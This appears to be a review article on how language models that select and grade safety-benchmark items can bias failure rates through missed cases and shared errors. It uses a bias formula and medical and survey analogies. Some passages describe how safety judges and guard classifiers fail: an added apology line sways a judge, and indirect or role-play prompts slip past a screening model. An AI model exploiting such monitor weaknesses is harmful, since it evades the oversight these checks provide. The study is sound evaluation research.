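# Circularity when language models curate the datasets used to evaluate language models

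## How language models select test items, and what makes the selection circular

To evaluate a language model, researchers or developers give it a set of prompts, questions or scenarios, grade its responses, and report a score. For a long time people chose most of these items by hand, but language models now do much of the selection, searching thousands or millions of candidates for the few that suit the test's purpose. The selecting model may be the same as the tested model, an earlier version of it, or a model from another company with much the same training data. If both models have trouble with the same kind of case, the selecting model may leave out items that the tested model would have failed, which makes the tested model's score too high. This dependence is called circularity: the content or grading of a test depends on the model being tested or on a related model.

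### The path of one item

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Their procedure includes every step relevant to this section. The example below follows a hypothetical user message to ChatGPT, "you're honestly the only one I can talk to", through those steps.

The message starts in the *candidate pool*, all the examples that the builders of a test consider before selecting any. Huang and colleagues took their pool from WildChat, a research collection of about 3.2 million real, anonymised ChatGPT conversations. They kept only the English ones and dropped duplicates, which left about 1.44 million.

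A *filter* then decides which candidates enter the evaluation set. It consists of a model, its prompt and its threshold. This test used three filters. The first, a small open model called Qwen3-VL-8B, picked out casual chat, which left 560,969 conversations. It then checked, one rule at a time, whether ChatGPT's reply to the user's opening message had broken any of ten rules. GPT-4o-mini and then Claude Opus 4.6 filtered what it kept, leaving 1,047 candidates, or roughly one in 1,400. The candidates a filter lets in form the *kept set*, and those it discards form the *rejected set*. If Qwen3-VL-8B took ChatGPT's reply to our lonely user for ordinary politeness, the message went into the rejected set, and the two stronger models could not recover it because they never saw it.

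Some builders then add a human check. Here, software cut the 1,047 candidates to 368 by removing near-duplicates, and people then removed more duplicates and some non-English messages by hand, which left 322. Models produced another 647 messages by rewriting conversations the filters had almost accepted, bringing the *evaluation set* to 969 messages.

The *target model*, the model under evaluation, responds to each message in the set. A *judge*, also a model, grades the responses. The score is the *failure rate*, the share of test items on which the target model shows the behavior the test should detect. Huang and colleagues count failures per rule, since one message can lead a model to break several. Across 26 target models, the rate ranged from 13.8% for Grok 4.7 to 67.3% for Grok 3.

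Two numbers describe how well a filter works. *Filter precision* is the share of kept candidates that belong in the set. *Filter recall* is the share of candidates belonging in the set that the filter kept. A *missed case* is a candidate that belongs in the set but that the filter rejected. If a pool contains 200 messages that belong, and the filter keeps 100 messages, 90 of which belong, its precision is 90%, but its recall is only 45% because it missed 110 cases.

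Recall also takes much more work to check than precision. Anyone can estimate precision by reading the kept set, which is small. Estimating recall requires looking in the rejected set, which in this example has more than a million conversations, nearly all of them irrelevant. Huang and colleagues call their pipeline "precise and cost-efficient", a description that doesn't cover recall.

### Why models took over the selecting

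Models select the test items mainly because the pools are too large for people to read. At thirty seconds per conversation, one person would need about 12,000 hours, or six working years, to read those 1.44 million conversations once. Huang and colleagues put the weak filter first because running Claude Opus 4.6 over the whole pool would have cost too much, even for a single rule.

*SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) fully automated the construction of a benchmark. Seven agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by writing and running code, turned a pool of two million harmful prompts into a benchmark of 23,446 in four days. Comparable benchmarks had typically taken more than a month. The filtering agent succeeded in 70% of trial runs, the lowest rate of the seven, but success seems to mean little more than finishing the task without a bug or a timeout, so the rate doesn't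 measure whether the agent kept the right prompts.

The practice goes back at least to 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. One model generated test questions, another filtered them, and crowd workers made spot checks. The resulting datasets included about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on AI risk, in 16 categories such as desire for power. People had written roughly a third of these questions, which allows a comparison with the model-written ones.

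In 2024, reviewers compared test questions written by people with questions written by a model, as part of an effort to rewrite such questions for AI safety benchmarking. They converted each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to guess whether a person or a model had written it. The classifier was right 99% of the time on questions about power-seeking. The reviewers then had a newer model write fresh questions, steering it towards topics that people had chosen, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%.

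This shows that the older model-written questions were a recognisable type, and that a test made of them covers different ground from a test that people wrote, but it doesn't show which test is better. Some of the difference may be trivial, because the human-written questions always ended with the word "Answer:" and the model-written ones never did. A model that graded all the questions for quality rated the model-written ones higher, by 8.1 to 7.2 out of 10. The reviewers also found that Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, but they report an inverted answer key in that category, which could account for a good part of the gap. The comparison leaves out the questions that the 2022 filter discarded, so it can't measure recall.

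Model-made tests have since spread. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the 102 published from 2023 onwards, 21 consist entirely of model-generated prompts or questions, most often from some variant of GPT-3.5. Very few contain natural conversations between users and models. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones, so a case left out of an early dataset can also be missing from later datasets that copy from it.

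That review counts who wrote the items, though, and it is harder to establish how many datasets used a model to select items. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers often run only part of a dataset, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, and in many cases document their selection criteria poorly or not at all.

### Ordinary error and four forms of circularity

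Every filter makes mistakes, and many of them aren't circular. For example, a filter might discard all messages in a file encoding it can't read. The test loses those cases, but there is no particular reason to think the target model would have failed on them more often than on the rest.

Circularity can lead the filter and the target model to make mistakes on the same items, because the same or similar training shapes both how the filter judges relevance and how the target model behaves. Shared mistakes are not inevitable, however. A filter identical to the target model but with perfect recall would miss no relevant items, and two unrelated models can both miss the same sarcastic remark. Circularity describes how the parts of a test are related, and researchers have to measure whether it produces shared mistakes.

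**The model that selects the test items is the model being tested or a related one.** In a hypothetical case, a company has its chatbot search old chats for hints of suicidal intent, then tests the next version on the chats it finds. The old version classifies "I've found a good home for my dog, so that's everything sorted" as good news and leaves it out. The new version would have replied with congratulations, but the company never finds out because the message isn't in the test.

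For *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote 3,350 harmful medical questions in Japanese, and the researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused to answer. This selection risked circularity because one of the five filter models, Claude Sonnet 4, was also tested on the benchmark, and many of the other tested models came from the same families as the filters. To check for an effect, the researchers compared models from those five families with three models from other families. Claude and GPT models scored far better on safety (about 8.8 out of 10, against 6.2 for the three outside models), but Gemini and DeepSeek models scored slightly worse than the outside models, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The researchers say they cannot fully rule out an effect, because they had only three outside models.

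This comparison is also limited to questions derived from the kept set. The 1,415 rejected questions include any harmful ones that at least four of the five filter models answered, and those may well have been the most informative in the pool.

**The filter is also the judge.** In this case one model can be wrong twice, in the same direction. Say a model looks for conversations in which a chatbot passes itself off as human, and it finds nothing odd in "as a parent myself, I understand". It drops the conversations where that phrase turns up. Later, when a target model uses the phrase in reply to some other message, it passes the reply. (A judge may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output above its quality as measured independently.)

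Claude Opus 4.6 is the last filter, the judge, and one of the target models in *EUDAIMONIA*. To address the risk in grading, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade every response. The ranking of the target models barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between any two judges, although failure rates shifted by as much as 12.8 points for a single model. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend much on the choice of judge. But all three judges graded responses to the same 969 messages, so the regrading does not test the effect of the filter.

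Selection is circular when the filter's labels also serve as the answer key. For example, a model that sorts complaints into threats and non-threats might file "I know which train you take" under non-threats. This hard case then stays in the test with the wrong answer, so a target model that calls it a threat is marked wrong, while one that makes the same mistake as the filter is marked right.

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses reference answers written by a model and defends the practice. It argues that a wrong reference answer penalises all target models equally and so doesn't change their ranking. This holds only if all of them are equally likely to share the mistake, and a model related to the one that wrote the answer is presumably more likely to share it. The paper also argues that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 each scoring 4.0 or above on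 68.8% of the items suggests that the reference answers to those items are sound, because at least one of the three would have departed from a faulty answer. That seems right for mistakes that models make independently, but a mistake that all three share with the answer key would produce the same high scores.

**The filter and the target model can have different names but share training data, or one may have learned from the other's outputs.** Suppose a university uses a model called Heron to filter test items, then tests Kestrel, a model from a different company. Kestrel's developer trained it on a million of Heron's answers but never disclosed this, so no public information connects the two models.

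*Preference Leakage* (2025) measures a similar effect in judges rather than filters. It tests how much a judge favours models trained on data generated by a relative of the judge. The average leakage score was 19.3% when the generator had inherited from the judge and used the same instructions, 8.9% when the two belonged to the same model family, and 2.8% when they came from different families. Leakage was greater between more closely related models, so using separate families helps a good deal. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) assigns the crucial roles in building its test to separate families.

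*Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of how well models turn scientific papers into policy briefs, calls the same concern "athlete as judge" and reports a direct check. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both lost 10 to 12 points when the test prompts came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of OpenAI's o3, and DeepSeek-V3 stayed ahead either way. Neither model seems to have gained from a test that its own family had helped to make. However, this swap cannot detect the effects of anything the two families have in common, which is the concern in this form of circularity.

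### Where a missed case could come to light

When a filter misses a hard case, it is difficult to see what later step in the process described above would reveal it. Human reviewers check only the items the filter kept. The target model never receives the missed message, so the judge has no response to grade and the failure rate doesn't include it. Swapping the judge, adding target models and reading the kept items more carefully are all sensible, but they happen after the filter has discarded the case.

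One way around this is to sample the pool at random. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did so at OpenAI with about 1.3 million real conversations. They replaced the old model's reply with one from a newer model and counted the misbehaviour. They compared the results with those from OpenAI's usual test prompts, which staff had selected for making earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts in the same categories.

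Random sampling removes the filter, but a model still has to detect the misbehaviour. In this study, GPT-5 graders labelled the replies of GPT-5-series models, and the same graders then measured the actual rate of misbehaviour after release. If the graders miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, they miss it both before and after release, and the forecast still looks accurate.

Another way to check a filter is to read what it rejected. Huang and colleagues did this on a small scale with their rewritten messages, some of which Claude Opus 4.6 had rejected for sounding unnatural. Seven people read pairs of messages and tried to pick the one a real user had written. They were right 29% of the time when the filter had kept the rewrite and 36% of the time when it had rejected the rewrite, compared with 50% for guessing. People found most of the rejected messages believable, so the filter had been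 discarding usable items.

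## How missed cases change the measured failure rate

A filter can discard usable items without distorting the measured failure rate if the target model would have failed on them about as often as on the items in the test. If it would have failed on them more often, the measured rate is too low. A short formula gives the size of the error.

### The bias formula

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot helps with harmful requests. It has 10,000 candidate prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter has a recall of 80%, so it keeps 800 harmful prompts and misses 200. (Assume for now that it also rejects all 9,000 benign prompts.) The chatbot gives harmful help on 40 of the 800 kept prompts, so the company reports a failure rate of 5%. The chatbot would also fail on 80 of the 200 missed prompts, but the company never runs them. The true rate is 120 failures on 1,000 harmful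 prompts, or 12%.

Let r be the filter recall (0.8), K the failure rate on kept cases (5%) and M the failure rate on missed cases (40%). Then:

true rate = rK + (1 − r)M = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

The company measures only K, so its error is:

measured rate − true rate = K − [rK + (1 − r)M] = (1 − r)(K − M)

In the example, the bias is 0.2 × (5% − 40%), or −7 percentage points. The first factor, 1 − r, is the share of harmful prompts that the filter missed. The second, K − M, is the difference between the chatbot's failure rates on kept and missed prompts. If either factor is zero, there is no bias, so even a filter with 50% recall gives the right rate when K equals M. With 99% recall, the measured rate is off by at most one percentage point, whatever M is.

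The "true rate" here covers the harmful prompts in the pool. A mismatch between the pool and the prompts users send is a separate error. When several filters run one after another, r is the recall of the whole chain. For example, three filters that each keep 90% of the harmful prompts reaching them have a combined recall of about 73%.

Survey statisticians use the same formula for nonresponse. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) explains that a survey's bias depends on both how many people fail to respond and how much they differ from those who do. The chapter cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. By analogy, low recall alone is weak evidence that a score is wrong. But differences between respondents and nonrespondents can matter a great deal. For example, people who do volunteer work are also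 more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates tend to overestimate volunteering.

That difference depends on why a filter misses cases. Suppose the filter reads only the first 500 words of each prompt and misses harmful requests that come later. The chatbot reads the whole prompt and refuses these requests as reliably as any others, so M equals K and the reported 5% is correct.

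Suppose a man asks how to keep his wife's location sharing switched on "because she keeps forgetting". The filter misclassifies this as a phone support question and rejects it, and the chatbot makes the same mistake and explains the settings. Misses of this kind push M above K and make the chatbot look safer than it is. But if the filter misses a slang name for a drug and the chatbot recognizes it and refuses, that kind of miss pushes M below K and makes the chatbot look less safe than it is. The first kind is more concerning because different models often share errors.

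Making the pool bigger doesn't help. With 800 kept prompts, the 95% confidence interval around the 5% runs from about 3.5% to 6.5%. With 8,000, it narrows to between 4.5% and 5.5%, still far below 12%. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the effect on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then calculated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. The error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

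### When nobody knows the failure rate on missed cases

The company can't calculate the 12%, because it never ran the missed prompts. If it knows the filter's recall, which people can estimate by reading a sample of the rejected set, it can still work out the best and worst cases. If the chatbot would have handled every missed prompt well, the true rate is 0.8 × 5%, or 4%. If it would have failed on every one, the true rate is 4% + 20%, or 24%. These bounds are 20 points apart because the filter missed 20% of the harmful prompts.

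Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, derive the same bounds for election polls and apply them to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Interviewers called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 responded. The pollsters gave a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the bounds on a candidate's support are almost 99 points apart, and more interviews at the same response rate wouldn't narrow the gap.

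Worst-case bounds overstate the uncertainty in tests, as they do in polls, but they show that when the measured failure rate is low, it can be much further below the true rate than above it. In the example, missed cases can make the chatbot's measured rate at most 1 point too high but up to 19 points too low.

Evidence about M narrows the range. If the company had good reason to think the chatbot fails on no more than 60% of the missed prompts, the upper bound would fall from 24% to 16%. Without such evidence, Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint, here 14%, because it can't be wrong by more than 10 points. A company that measured a 5% failure rate is unlikely to publish 14% as its headline figure, but it could easily report the range next to the measured rate.

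Some statistical agencies already have rules about bias from missing responses. *Nonresponse Bias Analysis*, a standard of the US National Center for Education Statistics, requires staff to assess the possible bias before releasing any data if the response rate at any stage of collection is below 85%. If an equivalent rule applied to recall, a filter with 80% recall would require the same assessment.

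### How missed cases can reverse a ranking

Missed cases can change how models rank, because they lower every model's failure rate by a similar amount only if K − M is similar for all of them. Suppose the company also tests a second chatbot, which fails somewhat more often on the kept prompts but much less often on the missed ones.

| | Kept prompts (800) | Missed prompts (200) | All harmful prompts (1,000) |
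|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 40 failures (5%) | 80 failures (40%) | 120 failures (12%) |
| Second chatbot | 56 failures (7%) | 20 failures (10%) | 76 failures (7.6%) |

The first chatbot wins the test by 2 points, but its true failure rate is 4.4 points higher.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, expresses the true difference between two models as a weighted average of their difference on kept items and their difference on excluded items. Li then calculates how much the difference would have to change between the two groups of items to cancel the measured lead. Here, the second chatbot has the lower overall failure rate if the first fails on the missed prompts over 8 points more often than the second does, since 0.2 × 8 points cancels 0.8 × 2 points. The actual gap is 30 points. If nothing is known about the missed prompts, a 2-point lead is certain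 to hold only when recall exceeds about 98%.

Reversals on this scale seem to be uncommon in the benchmarks that Li examined. One of them, WN18RR, tests how well models predict links between word meanings but leaves out 63% of the meanings it could have used as candidate answers. Restoring them reversed the order of one of 15 pairs of models, and that pair did not reverse under a second common metric. Li found no firm reversals among the 276 pairs on SWE-bench Lite or the 276 pairs on SWE-bench Verified, which are both subsets of a coding benchmark.

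MMLU-Pro is a more relevant case because models helped to select its questions. Its builders took a set of exam questions and dropped those that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li compared 154 models on the full original set and on the questions that survived, and found 36 firm reversals among 11,781 pairs. In every reversal, the model that fell behind was descended from two Llama 2 models whose family supplied four of the eight filter models. Li can't separate the effect of this filter from that of a later human review. This rule penalised the filter models' relatives, whereas a filter that misses its relatives' errors would favour them.

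Rankings are more fragile when models have close scores. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rebuilt five benchmarks from the questions that showed the least bias between model families. On four of the five, models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places more often than they did with comparable questions picked at random.

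### Benign prompts in the kept set

Filters also let in items that don't belong. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) quotes a well-known benign prompt that sounds harmful: "how do I kill a Python process?" (the answer is an ordinary computer command). Suppose the filter keeps 200 prompts like this along with the 800 harmful ones. Its precision is then 80%. How the benign prompts affect the score depends on how the responses are graded.

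If the judge sees that answering a benign prompt is fine, the 200 extra items all count as passes. The chatbot still has 40 failures, but now on 1,000 items, and the measured rate drops to 4%. If the judge assumes that every prompt in the test is harmful and counts any answer as a failure, a chatbot that answers all 200 has 240 failures, and the measured rate rises to 24%. (These figures match the earlier bounds only because the number of benign prompts happens to equal the number of missed ones.)

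The second kind of grading also rewards excessive caution. A chatbot that refused half of the benign prompts would score 14% instead of 24% without being any safer. The two kinds of filter error can also cancel out. If the chatbot answered 80 of the benign prompts and the judge counted each answer as a failure, the measured rate would equal the true rate of 12%.

Low precision is much easier to fix than low recall, because reviewers can remove the benign prompts. That may be one reason builders prefer strict filters. For *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document search in finance, law and patents, eight researchers checked two model filters by reading samples of both kept and rejected items. They sampled 120 rejected items per filter and found that 51 from one and 59 from the other were valid. *RARE* defends this by arguing that losing some valid content is better than keeping logically flawed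 questions. That preference is reasonable, because flawed questions damage a score directly. But losing valid items is harmless only if the tested systems would have done about as well on them as on the rest, and checking the rejected items for validity doesn't show whether they would have.

### Why checking the kept set is not enough

Say the company hires careful reviewers to read all 1,000 kept items. They remove the 200 benign ones, correct every grading mistake, and find 40 failures on 800 harmful prompts. Precision is now 100% and the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate is still 12%. The reviewers would have seen the same items and responses if the true rate had been 4% or 24%, because M does not affect the kept set.

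Giving some kept items extra weight is more promising. If the filter let through a few disguised requests like the husband's, the company could count each of them several times to make up for those the filter missed. This works if the missed prompts resemble the kept ones of the same type, but the disguised prompts that got through may well be the least disguised. If the filter rejected every prompt of a certain type, the company has no prompts of that type to weight. Li points out the same limit for benchmarks that exclude items by a fixed rule.

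### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. To find out how accurate a scan is, they compare its results with a more reliable procedure such as a biopsy. But doctors mostly send patients for a biopsy when the scan looks abnormal, so few of the cancers that the scan missed are ever found. Here, the scan corresponds to the filter, the biopsy to a careful human reading, and the scan's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) to filter recall.

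Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

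In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans, 50 had cancer, which gives an estimate of about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. Of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 5 had cancer, which gives an estimate of 50 among all 400. The scan therefore detected an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, which lowers its estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57%.

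The correction requires the choice of who has a biopsy to be effectively random among patients with the same scan result. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, cancer would be more common among them than among the other 360, and 57% would be too low. The same would happen if a reviewer read only the rejected prompts that came closest to passing the filter. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because it concerns patients whose true condition they don't know.

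De Groot and colleagues also note that if only the scan result determines who has a biopsy, the share of abnormal scans that turn out to be cancer is unbiased. That share corresponds to filter precision, which a benchmark's builders can estimate correctly from kept items alone. For recall, the doctors in the example could base their correction on at least 40 biopsies from the normal group. The benchmark's builders can't make that correction if nobody reads any rejected items.

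Checking only a few rejected prompts isn't enough either. Cronin and Vickers describe a 435-participant study of a cervical cancer test. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cancers, but one missed cancer would have lowered the figure to 70%. Missed cases are also rare among a filter's rejects. The company's rejected set has about one for every 45 prompts, so a reviewer who reads 45 at random could easily find none.

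Checking the rejected prompts by a cheaper method than the kept ones introduces bias. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures in which doctors planned X-rays for patients with a positive result and a follow-up phone call for those with a negative one. However, 181 patients with negative results had X-rays anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the figures, a negative result proved less reliable than the study had reported and fell short of the 97% reliability that doctors wanted. Having people read the kept prompts while a model rechecks the rejected ones would risk a similar bias.

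Even researchers who regularly work with such tests can overlook the problem. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had verification bias that their authors hadn't recognised.

### When the bias matters less

Many developers care less about the exact failure rate than about whether a new version is better than the old one. If both versions take the same test, the bias cancels out as long as K − M stays the same. Suppose a new version of the first chatbot fails on 3% of kept prompts and 38% of missed ones. The measured rate falls from 5% to 3% and the true rate falls from 12% to 10%, a drop of 2 points in each. Survey research offers some support for this defence. The National Research Council notes that relationships between variables can be accurate even when the averages are badly biased.

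The defence breaks down when the versions differ mainly on missed cases, as in these three hypothetical updates.

| | Kept prompts (the measured rate) | Missed prompts | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Update A | 1% | 40% | 8.8% |
| Update B | 4% | 60% | 15.2% |
| Update C | 5% | 10% | 6% |

Update A cuts the measured rate by four fifths but the true rate by only about a quarter. This could easily happen if the company used the same filter to find harmful prompts for training, because the chatbot would then practise only on the kinds of prompt the filter recognises. Update B appears to improve the chatbot but makes it worse. Update C halves the true rate, yet the company might drop it because the measured rate didn't change.

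Real comparisons between versions can go wrong in this way. In the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, results on the selected prompts indicated the correct direction of a change little more than half the time. People had selected the prompts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a model filter, but it does show that using the same kind of selected test for each version doesn't guarantee getting even the direction right.

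Stress tests have a better defence. If the purpose is to find out whether and how a chatbot can fail, the 40 failures on the kept prompts are real even though the company missed another 80. Engineers can study the 40 and fix what caused them. But the defence covers only the failures that the test finds. Suppose the engineers fix all 40 but the chatbot still fails on 40% of the missed prompts. The next run would find no failures, even though the true failure rate would still be 8%. If the company takes that result as a sign that the chatbot is safe, it is making a claim about the failure rate after all.

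## Which cases models mislabel, and whether they mislabel the same ones

When a filter misses cases, the size of the resulting bias in the score depends on whether the target model has trouble with the same prompts. Good evidence shows that models mislabel harm and that different models often make the same mistakes, but most of it concerns judges that grade responses rather than filters that select prompts.

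### How often models agree with people

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models from five families as safety judges. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about five kinds of harm, including self-harm and misinformation. Each judge read two responses to a prompt and said which was safer, or called a tie. Three people had labelled each of the 2,303 pairs, and the judges matched the majority label 62% to 71% of the time. Every judge scored below 60% on self-harm.

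The researchers then paired responses with copies that were identical except for an added opening line, "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The correct verdict is a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic copy almost every time. Command R tended to pick the original, and Command R Plus was nearly unaffected. In a more realistic test comparing two models' responses, adding the apology to one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the responses changed win rates by up to 29 points. Larger models agreed with people more often but weren't consistently harder to mislead. A judge can evidently score well on a dataset just because the safe responses tend to contain apologies.

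*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. Four judges built for safety grading rated responses from four open models, and most of the responses came from attempts to break the models' safeguards. People had labelled 6,642 responses on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Accuracy also varied with the model being judged. On responses to unaltered requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

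Those figures describe hard cases rather than an ordinary mix, because people labelled only the responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the plain refusals, which judges usually grade correctly. Nobody looked for harmful responses that judge had passed, so the study has the same gap as a benchmark whose builders never read the rejected set.

Two judges can also disagree substantially. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on 5.3 million responses and found that the measured rate of harmful responses differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attack methods and up to 24 for some target models. They had no human labels for these responses, so they couldn't tell which judge was wrong. They also found noise from sources other than grading. One attack's success rate against one model ranged from 71% to 85% depending on reasonable differences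 in formatting, filtering and numerical precision. Small datasets add further noise. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

Judges do much better on clear cases. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), an automated judge agreed with a human rater's label for 35 of 38 responses that complied with a request and 18 of 21 that refused. It agreed for only 5 of 27 responses that fell in between, offering some safe form of help.

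Asking a precise question also helps. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang and colleagues had six people check 90 responses, each against one specific rule. Two people reading the same response agreed 88.9% of the time, and the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant likewise suggest asking a judge whether a response contains a particular kind of content rather than whether it is safe.

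Some errors matter less in a filter than in a judge. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model's labels matched human labels on 86.4% of 7,838 texts, and its most common error was to label harmless text as hateful. In a filter that selects hateful text, this error lowers precision but doesn't cause the filter to miss hateful texts.

### What models miss

*Indirect wording.* *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a small model for screening prompts and describes the harmful prompts that the model let through. Some put the request inside a story or role-play, some asked for misinformation as if it were an ordinary writing task, and others contained no harmful-sounding words, like the husband's question about his wife's location sharing.

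*Missing context.* Other prompts that GLiGuard passed were harmful only in light of an earlier conversation, which it wasn't given. Responses can have the same problem. In two examples from *Safe for Whom?* (2025), advice that scored 5 out of 7 for safety with a generic user scored 2 or 3 once the graders knew the user's circumstances. A stronger filter can't solve this by itself, because the information isn't in the text. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult stranger writing to a 13-year-old or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams.

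As with the filter that read only the first 500 words of each prompt, these misses need not bias the score if the test gives the chatbot the missing context. If the chatbot lacks that context too, it and the labeling model are both likely to get the case wrong.

*Other languages and dialects.* Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent safety classifiers, on messages in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating hateful messages from harmless lookalikes. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin script, so the gap between languages was larger for these systems.

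The best-documented error with dialects is a false alarm. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. They argue that false alarms and misses both come from judging a message by its vocabulary instead of by what it does, but they admit that the evidence for the two errors comes mostly from different groups of speakers.

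Chatbots do not always fail most in the languages that filters handle worst. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A filter that misses prompts in those languages could therefore make one chatbot look safer than it is and another less safe.

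*New words and unfamiliar definitions.* *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on labeling user prompts as safe or unsafe. One dataset had 194 English prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, around when the models' training data ended. The best model reached an F1 score of about 0.67 without an explanation of the unfamiliar term (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Adding the explanation raised the models' average score by 0.06.

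Changing the definition of "unsafe" worked much less well. The models mostly kept applying the definition they had learned in training, even when the instructions gave a different one. So if someone building a specialised test uses a model to find conversations that encourage emotional dependence, for example, it may mostly return those it learned in training to label as harmful.

### Measuring shared errors

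How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models agree most of the time anyway. Suppose two models each label 1,000 prompts as harmful or harmless, and each mislabels 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 810 prompts and both wrong on about 10, so they will agree on about 82%.

Now suppose that both are wrong on 55 prompts instead of 10. Both are then right on 855, and they agree on 91%. A measure called error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

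(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (91% − 82%) / (100% − 82%) = 0.5

A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the models are wrong on exactly the same items. The ordinary correlation between the two models' errors is also 0.5 here because both have the same error rate.

Multiple-choice questions allow a further comparison, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. With four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time.

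This second measure, the share of matching wrong answers, doesn't carry over to a filter. When the only labels are harmful and harmless, two models that are both wrong always give the same label, so the share is always 100%. The important quantity for a filter is how often both models are wrong, which error consistency captures.

### How similar the errors are

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answer a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance predicts. Across 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

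Models matched more often when they had the same developer or underlying architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. On Helm, accuracy mattered most. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often, while having the same developer added about 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, a common architecture added about 8 points, a common developer about 7, and the same increase in accuracy about 5.

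Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. They used a refined version of error consistency that takes into account the probabilities models assign to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Harder questions accounted for little of this increase in similarity.

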